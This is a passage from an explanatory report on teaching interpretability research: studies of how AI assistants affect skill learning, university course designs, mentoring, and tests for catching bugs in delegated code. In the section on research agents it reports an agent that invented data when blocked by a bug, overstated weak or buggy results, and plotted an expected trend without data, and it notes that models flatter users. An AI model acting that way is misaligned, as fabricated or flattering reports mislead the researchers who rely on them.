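None of these studies measured skepticism or research taste. Evidence on whether learning about models helps people judge a chatbot's answers is also mixed. Lincroft and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru, in which a short lesson on how a language model works and where it fails did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, but made them ignore correct ones more often. If the same happened on the sorting test proposed earlier, learners would catch no more false findings and would reject more true ones. Clerc and colleagues found that a two-hour workshop made students more accurate at judging a model's responses. Both studies concern everyday use of chatbots, not deciding whether a feature's label is right.

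A direct comparison would not be hard to design. Learners who already know basic Python could be randomly assigned to an explorer or a notebook, with the same model, features and guidance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes a suitable task, predicting what a model will do with new inputs, with people who have seen no explanation as the baseline. Learners could investigate a feature for an hour and then predict which of 40 new words it will fire on. They could also sort true findings from planted false ones, and take both tests again a month later.

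The main obstacle is finding enough learners. If scores varied as much as in the PatchLens experiment, a study would need about 100 learners in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between PatchLens and Transformer Explainer.

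## When an AI assistant writes the code

In late 2026 a learner can type "Find out how well feature 6510 detects words that begin with S" and have a working notebook within minutes. The assistant picks the words, the sentence around them, the threshold and the control, then prints a table of hits and misses. Learners who started from an empty notebook used to make those choices themselves, but now they can accept the table without making any of them.

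Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes giving an agent (an AI model that runs code and acts on the results) a genomics model, an SAE and the genome of a common bacterium, with hardly any instructions beyond finding interesting features. Goodfire and its partners had already found and published one of the features the agent plotted. A beginner who handed in the resulting notebook would have looked very capable.

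The same kind of agent also invented data when a bug blocked its progress, described an F1 score of 0.5 as a meaningful signal, and accepted 100% accuracy that came from its own coding error. Those agents ran on 2025 models, and Goodfire expected many of the faults to fade as models improved. But Jaffe and Sherburn found that the much newer Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to measure random variation. Goodfire considers human checking the main limit on how much work research agents can do. Trainees who work with an assistant therefore need to recognize when its results are wrong, which they may not learn to do if it does all the work.

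### Programmers learning a new library

The closest evidence comes from a software study, Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 people who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a library for programs that run several jobs at once. After a short warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for two Trio tasks. One was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run.

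A random half of the participants had a chat assistant beside the editor. It ran on GPT-4o and could see their code and write a complete solution to either task. Everyone could search the web and was told to work as fast as possible. All participants then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. A gap this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.39). Everyone in the AI group completed the second task, however, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

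The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio functions wait for each other, which the quiz also covered. Shen and Tamkin think participants became better at debugging by fixing such errors themselves.

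That gives some support to the idea that debugging a notebook teaches more than the quirks of a library. However, the experiment randomised access to the assistant, not the number of errors, and the breakdown by question type was not preregistered. The quiz also tested people on faulty Trio code, and someone could do well on it and still trust a misleading plot because it looks tidy.

An earlier pilot with 20 people helps show which difficulties are worth keeping. The AI group was clearly faster, but the others had lost time on ordinary Python syntax, such as formatting text. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main experiment, and the AI group was no longer clearly faster, though the gap in quiz scores remained. So in the pilot, the assistant had probably saved people some trouble that had little to do with Trio.

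In the first pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite stricter instructions. Teachers who ask students to do their homework without an assistant should expect something similar.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant by how they used it.

| What participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
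|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the assistant find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

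The first twelve people averaged about 33% and the other twelve about 69%. The second figure is close to the 67% for people who had no assistant, so the second group's patterns seem to have avoided the loss without producing much gain. The 86% comes from two people and could easily be luck.

Participants chose how to use the assistant, and that choice may reflect what they already knew. A strong programmer may ask a conceptual question because that is all they need, while someone who is lost pastes in an error message. The low scores of participants who repeatedly used the assistant to debug could therefore be partly due to confusion they had from the start.

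People who retyped the assistant's code took longer than people who pasted it, but their quiz scores were not notably different. This is useful to know for anyone who tells students to retype code instead of pasting it.

### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen half could use AI, and about 70% of them did. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and a week later they took a longer test and wrote another essay.

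Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations, though this gain is less certain (p = 0.068). More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it lowers the first gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

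Contractor and Reyes also read the chat logs. Most AI users had asked for explanations, and a week later they were still 0.24 standard deviations ahead of students who had no access. The 9% who only had AI do the work were 0.24 behind, but this group was probably about seven people, so the true effect could be anything from a serious loss to a gain. Here too, students chose how to use the tool.

### Why the results conflict

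In the review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (May 2026), Fan distinguishes how well people perform with a tool from what they can do after it is gone. Fan also distinguishes how much help a system offers from how much of the thinking a person does. A person can put little thought into using a system that gives only hints, or study a complete answer closely.

The best evidence that the type of help matters is a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand secondary-school mathematics students. Access to ordinary GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. The versions were assigned at random, so a difference in ability cannot explain these results. But Fan points out that none of the reviewed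 trials randomised who did the thinking, so whether the student or the AI did it remains a likely but unproven explanation for the conflicting results.

The two experiments also gave participants different incentives and instructions. The programmers were paid a flat fee, told to hurry, and allowed to stop once their code worked. The undergraduates knew their task was to learn, earned lottery tickets for correct answers, and mostly used the full 35 minutes. With AI, they spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. A learner who uses an assistant to catch up on ARENA's exercises is much like the programmers, while one who sets aside an hour to understand activation patching, and keeps asking why it works, is closer to the undergraduates.

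The experiments also tested different things. Contractor and Reyes mainly measured familiarity with a topic, while Shen and Tamkin measured something closer to technical fluency. AI could improve a person's familiarity with a topic while harming their fluency. Neither experiment measured skepticism or research taste, and both used GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current assistants and did not run experiments on its own. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people using them don't even have to work out what to ask.

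A smaller experiment suggests that trying a problem before asking for help is worthwhile. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults arrange six objects using a set of clues. For part of the session, some participants could accept a small penalty to learn where one object belonged. Those who spent more of their time working alone before requesting help improved more, while the number of requests made no clear difference after controlling for independent effort. This is a correlation too, and a puzzle is much simpler than a research project. People who had used the help also did worse afterwards than their assisted scores predicted, so a teacher who judges them by assisted work will tend to overrate them.

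### Finished work as evidence of skill

In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) looks for the same problem in several years of records from 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Yao could not see who used AI, so the study measures a style of practice that AI use would tend to produce, with more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries.

After the release of ChatGPT, users with more of this style generally improved more slowly. Each additional standard deviation was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the association was weaker and could be due to chance. Among recent entrants to one of those contests, a bigger shift towards the style was associated with higher team scores, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p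 = 0.055).

Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds keep out people who let AI replace their practice and admit those who use it to practise better. Other explanations are possible, since solving a problem at the first attempt can also be a sign of skill. Whichever explanation is right, two learners can hand in the same correct notebook on feature 6510 when only one of them could have found the padding bug on their own. Their teacher needs at least one test without an assistant to tell them apart.

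### Nanda's trainees and the case for delegating

In Nanda's experience, however, language models seem to help newcomers. He mentors them through MATS, a research training programme, and wrote in September 2025 that his trainees of six months earlier had been strikingly better than those of a year earlier. He credited a good part of the improvement to better language models. He also thinks researchers who do not make these models central to their coding are making a mistake.

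This is one mentor's impression, and the later group may have arrived with more experience or had a mentor who had improved. It also describes only what people achieved with assistants. Suppose a trainee finishes two experiments a week alone and eight with an assistant. Their output has quadrupled, but if they still finish two when working alone, nothing shows that their own skill has grown. An employer may reasonably care more about the eight, because the trainee will have an assistant at work too, but some of those eight results may be wrong, and the trainee has to notice.

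Nanda's advice is much stricter for people who are still learning than for researchers. For ARENA's exercises, he recommends using a chat model only as a tutor and never copying its code. He also recommends that learners using a new library first try to write the code themselves. When AI has written most of a key experiment, he suggests recoding it by hand before writing up the results. This advice is close to what Shen and Tamkin's results would suggest.

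BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, advises people on a 30-hour research project to have AI write all their code from the start, in *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*. BlueDot argues that people develop research taste through many rounds of choosing an experiment and seeing the result, and that spending hours on code means fewer rounds. If an experiment takes six hours by hand and an hour and a half with an assistant, the project has time for twenty experiments instead of five.

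That is a good answer to the slow feedback that Nanda and Olah describe, and it may well be right for someone who can already code these experiments. But it only works if the learner chooses the experiments and the results are correct. If bugs produce five of a beginner's twenty results, the beginner will draw five false lessons about which ideas work. BlueDot advises learners to ask the same model for a summary of the code and to keep asking questions until they feel sure. This may catch some misunderstandings, but if the model misread the task, it can explain its mistake fluently. Goodfire suggests having a second model critique the work, and gives an example in which GPT-5 found an error in an experiment coded by Claude Sonnet 4.

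### What to write by hand

A reasonable working rule is to write a step by hand until one can recognise a faulty version, then delegate it to the assistant. The table applies this rule to the experiments described earlier. The rule is a judgement based on the studies above, and nobody has tested it on interpretability trainees.

| Step | At first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Installing libraries, fixing syntax, formatting plots | Delegate | Mistakes are usually visible and teach little about models |
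| Stating the claim, the prediction and the comparison | Decide before asking for any code | The assistant will otherwise make these choices unnoticed |
| Reading an activation at the right layer and token | Write by hand | A mistake still gives a plausible number |
| Patching, ablating and calculating the score | Write by hand | The conclusion depends directly on these steps |
| Repeating the experiment on more words or models | Delegate once the handwritten version works | The first version gives results to compare with |

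Writing code by hand here means working it out with the documentation open. The assistant can explain what a function does or why patching needs two prompts of matching length, as long as the learner writes the code. For the S feature, the learner might write a short program that handles 20 words. The assistant can then extend it to 12,000, and the extended program should give identical results for the original 20.

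Learners also need a limit on how long they struggle. They could work on an error for 15 minutes (the number is a guess), write down what they think caused it, and then ask for a hint instead of corrected code. But withholding direct help can go too far. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues with 329 students, who were much more likely to revise their work after specific feedback than after reflection prompts alone.

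### Checking delegated code

A learner can test an assistant's code without reading every line by running it on two cases with known answers. The first contains an effect the learner planted, which the code should find, and the second contains no effect.

Suppose the assistant has written code that measures how strongly a direction *d* is present in the activations for two groups of words. The learner takes 100 words and assigns 50 at random to each group. For every word in the first group, the learner adds 5*d* to the activation *a* at that word's token. If *d* has length 1, the new reading is

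*d* · (*a* + 5*d*) = *d* · *a* + 5,

so the code should report that the first group is about 5 higher on average. If readings normally vary between words with a standard deviation of 1, the difference has a standard error of 0.2, and the reported value should nearly always be between 4.4 and 5.6.

A wrong answer can also help locate the bug. A result near 0 suggests that the code is reading an earlier layer or the wrong token. If every sentence has ten tokens and the answer is about 0.5, the code is probably averaging over the whole sentence. The learner should write the few lines that plant the effect, because an assistant that gets the layer numbering wrong could make the same mistake in both places, and the errors would cancel.

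For the empty case, the learner runs the same code on two random groups without adding anything. The difference should be close to 0. Repeating this with 100 random splits is better, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate should report a difference in about five of them. If it reports a difference in 30, the code may be counting ten sentences about the same word as ten independent pieces of evidence.

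Both tests are necessary because code that always reports an effect will pass the test with a planted effect, and code that never finds one will pass the test with no effect. The learner should also keep the code unchanged between the two runs and avoid telling the assistant which run has the planted effect. In one of Goodfire's examples, an agent that cannot download a dataset plots the trend it expected to see.

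Chanin and colleagues' work on feature absorption provides two checks for ablation code. Removing feature 1085 on the word "short" should reproduce the large drop in the spelling score that they found, while removing an unrelated feature should hardly change the score.

These tests show whether the code measures what the learner asked for, but the learner may have asked for the wrong thing. A correctly coded search for induction heads can still pick out a head that only attends a fixed distance back, so the comparison is one of the things to decide before requesting any code.

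The same idea can help a learner decide when to stop writing a step by hand. A partner takes a working notebook and plants one silent bug in that step, such as reading from the wrong layer or leaving out the space before each word. The learner has half an hour to find it without an assistant. A learner who finds two or three such bugs can delegate the step with some confidence. Otherwise, the learner should write it by hand again, preferably for a different model so that copying the old code is not enough.

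## Combining the two and moving to open questions

A learner who can find a planted bug in a patching notebook still has to decide what to patch, and whether anyone needs the answer. Exercise writers and explorer designers make most of these decisions in advance. Northeastern University, Stanford and Neel Nanda each have a plan for moving learners from ready-made tasks to research. None of the three has published a measure of what learners gain. Their plans differ in what learners choose for themselves and who corrects them.

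### An hour on humour

The computer scientist David Bau taught Neural Mechanics, a graduate course at Northeastern, from January to April 2026. According to Northeastern University (2026), each team had a doctoral student from another field, one or more computing students and a mentor from Bau's lab. Each team chose a concept from the outside field, such as uncertainty in economics, and tried to write a publishable paper on how language models represent it.

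The week 2 class on humour features combined an explorer and a notebook in one hour. Students spent the first 20 minutes searching Neuronpedia for features related to jokes and puns. For each promising feature, they noted the strongest examples, what else activated it and what did not, then compared their findings with classmates. For the next 15 minutes they studied a single feature, checking whether it fired at the start of a joke or at the punchline and looking for similar features in other layers. In the last 25 minutes they used that feature for steering in a notebook.

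Looking for a feature's limits before steering with it helps students work out why a run failed. If the feature fired on any informal writing, for example, steering with it might make an answer chatty without making it funny. But the steps for the hour don't include steering with an unrelated feature for comparison, so a student could still mistake a general disturbance in the model's output for humour.

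The homework that followed was more demanding. Northeastern University asked each team to write 10 to 20 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in the team's concept, and to compute a steering direction from the average difference in activations. Teams also found three to five related features on Neuronpedia, steered with both kinds of direction, and tried to explain which worked better. Someone who only browses features might never learn that 20 pairs of prompts can produce a direction that competes with them.

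### One team's first month

From week 2, teams regularly showed the class new plots, at first from the logit lens or Neuronpedia. They moved on to causal tests in week 5, probes in week 6 and repeated experiments in week 8. In week 9 they tested their findings on other models or more varied data, and in week 11 they reviewed each other's drafts. The final paper was due on 22 April.

One team of students studied how models represent power between people. In a class transcript from 27 January, posted by the Bau Lab (2026), they describe running sentences containing the word "power" through the logit lens to see whether anything coherent appeared. Two days later they had sentences that implied power without naming it, such as one about people waiting three hours for someone to arrive. They had also noticed that a model's decision seemed to change in its last few layers, and wondered whether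 this revealed a hidden opinion.

According to the Bau Lab transcript of that class, Bau loved the story but called the evidence "one leg of the stool". He asked what research question this was leading to. A second kind of evidence might be an intervention that switched the effect off, and a third might be a difference between models with different training.

By 19 February the team was patching activations. The students asked a model whether Tony exercised power in sentences such as "Tony reassigned them to the basement office" and "They reassigned Tony to the basement office". Patching at the end of the sentence changed the answer. But one student expected the same pattern for any true-or-false question, including ones unrelated to power. This objection is better than those most plots prompt, because it suggests asking about something else as a control and seeing whether the result changes.

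The students also worried that they were only detecting forceful verbs such as "fired". They planned about 3,000 sentences covering roughly 220 situations, including some with verbs that are ambiguous on their own, such as "surround", which can describe a national army around a militia or water around an island.

Bau then raised a problem that no control could fix, asking why a team would look inside the model if it could just ask the model who has power. He suggested that the team might not trust the model's answer, or might want to know which words led to it. An explorer could have produced the first plots, but people raised the later questions, which in less than a month moved the discussion from whether there was anything to see, to what the evidence supported, to why the result would matter.

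### Teaching students to distrust a probe

Bau opened the 19 February class by describing a mistake he had made. He and a student had trained probes to read the board from the activations of a network that plays Othello. Linear probes were right about 75% of the time and a two-layer probe about 98%, so they published the result using the two-layer probe.

Nanda showed soon afterwards that a linear probe could reach about 99% if it was restricted to every other turn. The network recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, not whether it was black or white. A white disc that stays on its square is "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next, so a linear probe trained to find "white" on all turns misses the pattern. Bau told the class that he should have suggested testing a subset of the data, and that looking at raw data for a while can show researchers that they are asking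 the wrong question.

The other lesson was that a powerful probe can learn a task by itself, even if the model knows nothing about it. The researcher John Hewitt proposed checking this with a control task. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the researcher gives every word a random tag, so that "cat" might always be 37 and "dog" always 15, and trains the same kind of probe on the random tags. The check is

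selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a two-layer probe scores 99% on parts of speech and 97% on random tags. Its selectivity is only 2 percentage points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the model. A linear probe that scores 85% and 60% on the same tasks has a selectivity of 25 points and is better evidence despite being less accurate. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's own explanation, likewise argues that the better a probe is at memorising, the less its accuracy has to reflect the model.

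One student thought this was unfair to strong probes. Bau's class answered by comparing the probe to a student who takes an exam with ChatGPT. If that student gets full marks on both the real exam and a nonsense one, the teacher can't conclude that the student knows nothing, only that the exam was a bad test. Another student asked how to choose the control task. Bau admitted that this is a weakness of the method, because a control task that is too hard makes any probe look good by widening the gap between its real and control scores.

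Random tags can't catch every error. Northeastern University's *Tutorial* on probes describes a probe that counts the vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy, although the model probably never uses the count. To test whether the model uses what a probe finds, students have to alter the direction the probe found and check whether the output changes. A probe for "France" can also detect "Paris" instead if most of the training sentences mention both.

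Two teams then presented results with related problems. One asked whether a model tracks who is speaking in an unlabelled transcript. A student used Claude to write 20 conversations of 80 turns each between Alice and Bob. In some conversations, the student could almost draw a line by eye between the two speakers' activations. But with only 80 turns, a line could separate almost any labels, so a clean split on the same turns is very weak evidence that the model tracks the speaker.

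The student had already tested whether a direction learned from some conversations worked on others. It barely beat chance, while shuffled labels and random directions scored at chance. Another probe predicted the topic better than it predicted the speaker. The student suspected that the direction reflected Alice and Bob's opposing opinions, and planned to make them agree from turn 50 to see whether the separation disappeared. Bau called this a "nice negative result" and suggested randomly assigning turns to speakers as a further control.

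The economics team seemed to have a stronger positive result. It had patched activations between 100 pairs of certain and uncertain statements, and patching one layer recovered about half of the difference in the model's answers. But in the team's plots, the two groups were already separate at layer 0, where the model has hardly begun to combine words. According to the Bau Lab transcript, Bau suspected that the team had found a difference in vocabulary. To change the uncertainty while keeping the same words, a classmate proposed swapping the numbers within a sentence, so that "20% growth and 0.1% variance" became "0.1% growth and 20% variance".

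This is frequent, specific feedback on skepticism, some of it from other students. But the transcripts do not show whether the course made anyone more skeptical. The student with the shuffled labels may have learned that habit elsewhere, since the course required deep learning, probability and PyTorch, and many of its students were already doing doctoral research. Northeastern invited students to join a study of learning outcomes, but no published results are known as of December 2026.

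### Rebuilding a figure at Stanford

Stanford first offered its own course, CS221M, in spring 2026. It had five weeks of notebook-based lectures, four weeks of guest lectures, and a week of presentations. For the final project, worth 75% of the grade, groups of two or three students rebuilt a key figure from a published paper and explained it. According to Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*, the instructors graded projects on whether students had replicated the figure and whether a classmate could follow the explanation. Every group had a mentor who worked in the field.

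To explain a figure, students have to not only get a cell to run but also say why the researchers ran the experiment, what each axis measures and how the plot supports the conclusion. If their version doesn't match the original, they have a reason to look for a bug or an undocumented choice.

The grading is less helpful for teaching skepticism. It rewards students for matching a known figure, so it could encourage the behaviour that physics teachers saw in students trying to confirm the pendulum formula. A group might reproduce a figure perfectly and then find that the effect vanishes on ten new prompts. The published criteria do not mention credit for that discovery, though a mentor may well encourage it. Students also get little practice at choosing a question, because the question comes from the paper.

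It would help if each group added one panel that the original figure lacks, after writing down what they expect it to show. For example, a group rebuilding a patching result could insert activations from an unrelated sentence. The instructors would grade the choice of comparison and the interpretation, whether or not the original claim held up. In 2026 the project check-in on 13 May was three weeks before the presentations on 3 June, which is probably enough time for one more panel.

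### Nanda's short projects

Nanda's plan, last updated in September 2025, is for people learning mostly on their own. He advises them to spend at most a month on the basics, mixing papers with coding tutorials such as ARENA's. By the end of that time, they should be able to code activation patching and linear probes on a small model, use an SAE, and find the texts that most strongly activate a feature.

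Nanda advises learners to then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. If they learn nothing in two hours, they should try a different approach, and after two or three dead ends they can drop the problem. They end each project by spending at least an hour reviewing what worked, what went wrong and what to do differently. Later projects run in sprints of one or two weeks, and learners stop after each sprint unless the project looks very promising.

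The main advantage of short projects is that researchers review their work more often. In four working weeks, someone could complete and review between four five-day projects and twenty one-day projects, while someone who starts with a six-month project might review the whole project only once. The plan draws on a lot of experience, since Nanda has supervised more than 20 papers, according to *How I Think About My Research Process*. But nobody has compared people who follow it with people who start a long project straight away.

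The reviews depend on the learner noticing what went wrong. Nanda tells learners to look for flaws and alternative explanations, test them with experiments, and keep a running list of what they believe and why. If a learner never thinks of the right alternative, a false finding will go on the list as a success. One remedy is to give a finished project to another learner every fortnight and allow them two hours to try to disprove its main claim.

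Nanda wants beginners to leave research taste for later, so he tells them to borrow a question from a mentor or extend a published paper. Deciding later whether to continue or stop is good practice, but learners who stop usually never find out whether the idea was good. They could fill in some of the missing results by keeping a list of abandoned ideas and checking a year later whether anyone else made them work.

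### When the tool chooses the question

Searching Neuronpedia for features related to legal precedent takes about a minute. If the model or layer has no published SAE, the same search might first require days of work. A beginner with one free weekend will sensibly choose a project that needs only the quick search. If thousands of beginners do the same, many of them will study whatever was easiest to look up.

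Northeastern University teaches a more careful version of this choice. *Neural Mechanics Week 1* (Bau, 2026) describes exploratory experiments as a toolkit for testing whether a question is feasible. The university's *Finding a Good Research Question* tells teams to look for "signs of life" inside a model before committing months to a project. If the first few hours show nothing, the tools or the hypothesis may be wrong, or current methods may not work on that subject.

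That is good advice for finishing a paper by April, but it favours subjects that the available tools can already detect. The steering homework does too, since it suggests that a team whose first concept does not steer well should try another from its list. It also requires only five test examples for each demonstration. Suppose steering has no real effect, and each steered answer has an even chance of seeming closer to the concept than the normal answer. Then at least four of the five will seem closer about 19% of the time (6/32). A team that tries three concepts has a 46% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − (26/32)³).

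The team may then spend the semester on a concept that passed the test only by chance. Repeating the test on new examples before committing is a simple precaution. The course's grading is also a partial safeguard, since Northeastern University's *Week 0* defines success as a rigorous investigation and notes that careful negative results are publishable.

Nanda warned in 2025 that the field was near the end of a fad for incremental SAE research, meaning papers that made small changes to the standard method or applied it to one more task. He counted some of his own papers among them. He often saw newcomers working on subjects he thought were no longer productive.

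Easy access to SAEs may have contributed, but Nanda's explanation is that people who catch up by reading older papers may not realise the field has moved on. Nobody has separated the effect of the tools from that of the literature. A rough test would be to collect project ideas from learners before and after a month with an explorer, and compare them with ideas from learners who spent the month on notebooks covering several methods.

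The warning also has limits. Nanda does not ask for novelty in first projects, because the aim is to learn. Someone who spends three days on an unoriginal SAE experiment can still learn to choose a control. Nanda still recommends SAEs for investigating strange behaviour when the researcher does not know what to look for.

Neuronpedia has also changed since then, adding the Jacobian Lens and several other tools that go beyond SAEs during 2026. ARENA's exercises also cover other topics, such as induction heads. This wider choice of methods makes it less likely that every beginner will study the same thing. But learners who pick a method first and then look for something to do with it are still basing their research question on the tool.

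Nanda's own team now works in the opposite order. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a concrete task that shows whether the work is useful, then starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model and reading its written reasoning. Researchers move to more complicated methods only if those fail. Curiosity-driven exploration is still welcome, with a time limit and a task at the end to check the findings.

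A beginner can copy this by completing the sentence "If the answer is yes, then someone should…" before opening any tool. The power team might complete it with "check whether the model gives worse advice to people who sound junior". They could start by comparing the model's advice to different people, which requires no access to activations. If the advice differs, probes and patching could help find out why.

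### What a mentor adds

An explorer shows the result of a test the user requested, and an exercise checks for the answer its author expected. If a learner never asks whether uncertain sentences simply contain different words, neither tool will reveal the omission. A mentor can notice it by drawing on mistakes that never made it into papers. Bau's story about Othello is useful to a beginner partly because the problem wasn't apparent from the published accuracy of 98%.

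Mentors can also tell learners to stop working on a failing project. Nanda counts pressure to change direction among the most valuable things mentors provide, and was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. By the third week of a failing project, a learner has reasons to continue that have little to do with the evidence, and they can keep running experiments in a notebook for as long as they like.

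In an interdisciplinary team, some of this help can come from people who aren't interpretability researchers. Northeastern tells computing students to pay attention when a legal scholar gets excited about a question, and to ask why when the scholar is indifferent. The scholar's reaction is quick feedback on whether a problem matters outside computer science. It is not much use for judging whether a probe is sound, so the team also needs advice from an interpretability researcher.

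Mentors make mistakes too. Bau rightly urged his student to use a linear probe but did not suggest the subset that would have made it work. Nanda warns that many mentors are not great researchers and may have poor taste. A learner who adopts a mentor's preferences without testing them may just replace a tool's bias with the mentor's. In Olah's exercise, a mentor rates a list of ideas. Having two mentors rate the same list would at least show where their preferences differ.

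The greatest difficulty is a shortage of class time and mentors. On 19 February, presentations by three Northeastern teams took more than an hour, and the class decided that each team would present every other week. That gave students more time for experiments but halved the number of public critiques. Stanford received more than 200 applications for CS221M and could not admit everyone, partly because it had too few mentors.

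People without a mentor can get some of the same help from each other. Two learners who swap projects every week can look for missing controls in each other's work, even if neither knows which questions are worth pursuing. Nanda also suggests asking an AI model for criticism while pretending that someone else made the claim, because models tend to flatter the user. A criticism can sound expert and still be wrong, so the learner should check each one with an experiment.

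### Where to start

The best order depends on what the learner already knows. A programmer can test an idea as soon as they have one, but may not have seen enough features to know what is unusual. A lawyer or biologist can recognise a bad example that a programmer would miss, and should not have to learn Python before using that knowledge. In a three-hour class, neither group has time to install software.

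In the afternoon session below, the instructor prepares the notebook in advance, and students change only the word list and the comparison. The session ends with two claims about the feature, one true and one false, and students don't know how many are false. The orders in the table are judgements based on the evidence about both kinds of tool, and nobody has tested them against alternatives.

| Learner | Order | Reason for the order | Sign that it is failing |
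|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer who codes | Spend an hour on one feature in an explorer, with its label covered. Test the same feature in a notebook. Finish the basics within a month, then do projects of one to five days, with another person checking some of them. After that, write a question before choosing a method. | The explorer provides a guess, and the notebook tests it while the learner still remembers making it. Short projects allow several corrections before a long one begins. | Every project uses the same tool, or the learner has gone a month without dropping a belief. |
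| Domain expert who does not code | Write 20 clear examples of a concept and 20 near misses. Try them in an explorer. Agree on a prediction and a control with a partner who codes, then read the examples behind each plot. | Writing the examples first keeps the model's most obvious features from redefining the concept. The expert also takes part before the code has fixed what the team measures. | The expert only approves finished plots, or the team drops the near misses because they spoil the result. |
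| Instructor with one afternoon | Have students predict labels for 20 minutes and test sentences in an explorer for 40. Count hits and misses in the prepared notebook for an hour. Give them 40 minutes to judge the two claims and 20 to discuss their evidence. | Students commit to a guess, see what the dashboard left out, and use that lesson on a new claim the same day. | Students are still fixing software after the first hour of the notebook's planned start, or most of them reject both claims. |
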